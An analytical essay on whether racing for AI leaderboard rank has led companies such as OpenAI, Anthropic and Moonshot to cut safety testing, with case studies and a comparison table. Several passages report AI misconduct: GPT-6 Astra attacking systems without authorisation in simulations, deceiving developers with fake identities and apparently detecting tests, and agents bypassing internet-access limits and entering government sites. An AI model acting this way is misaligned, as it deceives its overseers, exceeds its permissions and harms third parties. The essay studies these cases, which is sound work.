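The race models predict that a company with a close rival will take fewer precautions. Showing that competition for national rank has had this effect on a real AI release would require evidence of four things: the company released the system earlier, or tested it less, than it had planned; it did so because of a rival's place in a ranking; its managers were acting for their country's standing and not for revenue or security; and the release was more dangerous as a result. None of the best-known cases meets all four conditions.

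### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

On 28 January 2025, the day after American technology shares fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called DeepSeek's R1 model impressive for its price and wrote, "we will pull up some releases" (BGR, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*, 2025). Three days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, described o3-mini as a response to DeepSeek.

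But o3-mini, the most famous example of a supposedly early release, came out on the schedule OpenAI had set before R1. In December 2024, OpenAI said the model could be ready by the end of January, once outside researchers had tested it. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that a version was final and would be released in about a couple of weeks, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. OpenAI released it exactly 14 days later.

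Altman may have meant other products. On 2 February OpenAI announced Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Mercer and colleagues mentioned speculation that DeepSeek would make OpenAI rush its next release to protect its market position, but thought it was too early to tell.

The post is good evidence that R1 put pressure on OpenAI, but it mentioned R1's price, not its Arena rank or China. OpenAI also responded to competition by cutting its prices twice during those days, and price cuts carry little safety risk.

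### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called the change reckless (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

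Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published new safety rules. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still do slower "deep dives". When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the Financial Times report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to this document.

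The explanation is partly convincing. GPT-4 was a new model, much larger than its predecessor, and a modest update to an existing model may not need six months of testing. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that someone has already thought of, and a week leaves experts little time to find others.

Eight sources are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI tested its models for less time than before. They don't show that a dangerous model was released or that OpenAI broke a plan. Even employees may not know what the plan was. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

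This is the best evidence that competition has reduced testing, but it is weak evidence about China's role. City AM reported that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, all of which are American.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The April 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

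The clause has a reasonable purpose. If anyone can already download a model that helps with a certain kind of attack, withholding a better-guarded model with the same ability prevents little harm. But the clause could let standards fall from one company to the next. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 40 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 per cent. OpenAI could cut its figure to 50 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's lower figure to justify weakening its own safeguards.

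The condition about overall risk should rule out such a large cut, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

The clause concerns missing safeguards, so a rival's high rank alone would not trigger it. OpenAI had a plausible reason to use it in July 2026, because Kimi K3 was a capable open-weight model with weak safeguards. In the next five weeks, OpenAI published two statements about its safety rules, and in both it made the rules stricter and did not use the clause.

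Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, has moved closer to making safety depend on rank. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a commitment to stop on its own if the safeguards were not ready. TIME reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw little sense in one-sided commitments while competitors were moving ahead. In the new version, Anthropic promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

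A company that follows such a rule has less reason to delay a release when it thinks it is behind, so a misleading leaderboard could affect whether it delays. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and nobody has linked the change to the release date of a particular model.

### Late safety reports and a "code red"

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it advertised the model's first place on Arena but didn't publish the safety report until about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety report in August. A late report doesn't show that a company did fewer tests, since it may have finished them before the release and written them up afterwards.

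OpenAI's "code red" is the clearest case of a company reacting to a rival's success. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it took first place on Arena. In early December, news outlets reported that Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed other projects, including advertising, and released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Moving people from advertising to ChatGPT doesn't reduce safety testing, and the reports didn't show that OpenAI had cut GPT-5.2's tests. National prestige is an unlikely motive because Google is also American.

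### What American companies did after Kimi K3

Within five weeks of K3's success on 16 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. One would expect the opposite if losing first place to China made American companies hurry.

On 7 August OpenAI reported that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slower until OpenAI had the right safeguards.

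On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring alone needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

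OpenAI's stated reasons were Astra's hacking ability and the July incident in which its models attacked Hugging Face. Neither statement mentioned K3 or China. Politics may also have played a part. Just over a week before the second statement, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot.

Anthropic, by contrast, announced that month that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore risked falling behind its closest American rival at an awkward time.

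New American models still came out quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after its warning, and two more GPT-6 models later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) called the pace "breakneck". ABC News reported that by mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

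A frontier model takes months to train, so the four companies had probably started work on most of these models before July. They may still have released some of them sooner than planned to overtake K3, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the original schedules.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have been riskier than the models before it. UK AISI reported on 28 September that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it created fake identities to deceive developers and sent harmful code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI had delayed the model for safety reasons and then released it anyway, so a delay does not prove that the released model is safe.

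### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day as the UK AISI report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the limits of its task and whether it honestly reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

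Jackson noted that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer for an upgrade. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September after several incidents, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In one incident, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an agent got around limits on its internet access and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. In others, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites.

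Safety may not have been the only reason for OpenAI's caution. Demand for Astra was so high in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company loses less by delaying a model that it would struggle to run for everyone who wanted it.

These decisions are strong evidence that competition doesn't always override safety. They don't rule out an effect, because OpenAI might have waited longer without rivals. Jackson was more worried about Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were further behind. That fits the experimental finding, which was not very robust, that players who are behind tend to take more risks.

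### Chinese developers and models that nobody can recall

Less is publicly known about how Chinese companies test their models. DeepSeek published a detailed safety evaluation of R1 in Nature in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. The company rated R1's safety as moderate, and as better when combined with its own system for filtering dangerous requests, which people who download R1 don't get. In its own tests that September, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to misuse than American ones.

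Chinese organisations have published some general commitments and rules. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a voluntary framework for managing risks from frontier models. China's regulator checks models mainly for forbidden content, but officials also worry about other dangers. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could help people find and exploit security flaws, and named Claude and GPT as examples, ABC News reported.

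None of this shows whether competition for rank has shortened Chinese testing. Some commentators suggested that DeepSeek timed R1 to coincide with President Trump's inauguration, but Mercer and colleagues pointed out that the company might have wanted to finish before the Chinese New Year. Moonshot very probably timed K3 for the Shanghai conference, but it has not published an earlier schedule that would show whether it cut testing to meet that date.

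A hurried release does more lasting damage if the model is open-weight, because the developer can't recall it or repair its safeguards once people have downloaded it.

Small versions spread even more easily. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models, and someone ran one on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. It produced only 1.2 tokens a second, too slow for most purposes, but it would be impossible to keep track of machines that small.

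### The cases compared

| Case | Earlier or less tested than planned? | Was a rival's placing the reason? | Was national standing the motive? | Did risk rise as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | No, it was on schedule | R1 added pressure, but Altman mentioned its price | No evidence | No evidence |
| Shorter testing at OpenAI, April 2025 | Less testing than before, according to eight people | Competition in general | Unlikely, as the named rivals were American | Plausible, but nobody measured it |
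| OpenAI's competitor clause, April 2025 | Not tied to a release | No, it concerns rivals' safeguards | No evidence | Only if OpenAI uses it |
| Late reports from Google and xAI, 2025 | Late publication; testing unknown | Unknown | No evidence | Unknown |
| OpenAI's "code red", December 2025 | Unknown | Yes, at least partly | Unlikely, as the rival was Google | No evidence |
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Weaker commitment, not tied to a release | Partly, as it now depends on who leads | No evidence | Plausible |
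| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Possible | Weak safeguards, but no known link to haste |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No, OpenAI slowed it down | No evidence | No evidence | Riskier in simulations, but not because of haste as far as anyone knows |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No, OpenAI cancelled it | No | No | No |

The evidence is weakest on national motives. Company leaders use national arguments, especially with politicians. Speaking for OpenAI, Altman told the Senate in 2025 that an American-led version of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a commercial, a national and a human way of looking at AI development in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* in November 2026. They may well care about all three. But a company that wanted permits for data centres or lighter regulation would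 have reason to talk about the national interest anyway, so such statements are weak evidence of why it chose a release date.

### Does speed protect the American lead?

Sacks argues that American companies should keep releasing models quickly because they are only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. But on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A six-week delay by every American company would use up 15 to 23 per cent of the lead Sacks describes if Chinese companies did not slow down.

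In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study real examples of deception and cheating in current models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

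If the United States alone slowed down for a year, the slowdown would last longer than the entire lead Sacks estimates, although the lead might shrink by less than a year because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, followed by an attempt to reach an agreement with China, while the United States keeps its export controls.

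The opposing argument is that going faster doesn't make a lead more useful. Suppose an American company stays six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. It can make people safer by spending some of that time testing its model and helping banks and hospitals fix the flaws the model finds. If it spends all six months building the next model instead, it will still be six months ahead, but with a more dangerous system that it understands no better.

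*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) takes this argument furthest. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both if the US government races to build advanced AI and if private companies continue with little regulation. In their view, a lead can't prevent a catastrophe if nobody knows how to control the leading system. Their ratings are judgements, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt.

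Sacks's side has a good reply for some kinds of risk, including hacking. OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to spread beyond a few American laboratories before long. If so, defenders need strong models soon, and withholding American models could leave them less prepared for attackers who use Chinese ones. But a company can get much of the benefit of a fast release, with less of the risk, by giving defenders early access without releasing the model to everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

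Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang made a simpler case for speed in September, when he told foreign technology ministers that the worst outcome was to be "left behind" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). He was talking about countries that fail to use AI, not companies that release a model a month later. Nvidia also earns more if those countries buy more chips.

### Publishing safety results beside ranks

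Leaderboards could show safety results, such as how often a model helps with overtly malicious requests, next to each model's rank. Had they done so for K3, readers would have seen its weak safeguards beside its first place, instead of a week later in a separate report. The World Bank's experience with published rankings suggests that they can change behaviour, but also that people learn to improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

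Safety scores can also be misleading because some models can detect when they are being tested. If GPT-6 Astra behaved better whenever it detected a test, its safety score would be too high. There is no good evidence yet that publishing safety scores on leaderboards changes when companies release their models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using a shared measure of ability as a brake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A company whose model passed a threshold would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

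perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always one-quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on voters' taste. But Pachocki accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what a model gains by reasoning before it answers, 凤凰网 reported. The figures OpenAI published also come from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. If crossing a threshold brought extra duties, companies would want to look less capable on the test, the opposite of their incentive on a leaderboard, so someone independent would have to run it.

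### Outside evaluators and common rules

Embedded evaluators could provide that independence. They are outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees, as some bank supervisors do. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in September 2026, and the company began working with staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in October. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

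Embedded evaluators can examine unreleased models and training methods, which no leaderboard covers. They could also find out whether a company had cut its tests short to meet a deadline, evidence that most of the cases above lack. But the arrangement is only weeks old, and no company has yet said that embedded evaluators made it delay a release. The evaluators can't stop a release themselves, so their influence depends on what managers, customers and governments do with their findings.

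Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterward. This is plausible, but it is one executive's account of his own company's influence. Amodei also admits that Anthropic has more of this influence when it leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

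Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing out to less cautious ones. According to Siddiqui, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, although agreement could be hard to reach. Amodei notes that some forms of cooperation could also be legally difficult without the government's support.

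Critics don't want the companies to write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for a slower one. A general slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead. This is a good reason for a government to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits would be unnecessary. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI systems could be used to improve themselves.

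American law would not reach most of what Moonshot or DeepSeek does in China. Testing an open-weight model is most useful before the developer publishes its parameters. Moonshot first offered K3 through its own service for 11 days, long enough for the British and American institutes to publish preliminary results. It then released the parameters despite their findings about K3's safeguards. A longer gap would allow more thorough tests, but it would prevent harm only if the developer were willing to change its plans in response.
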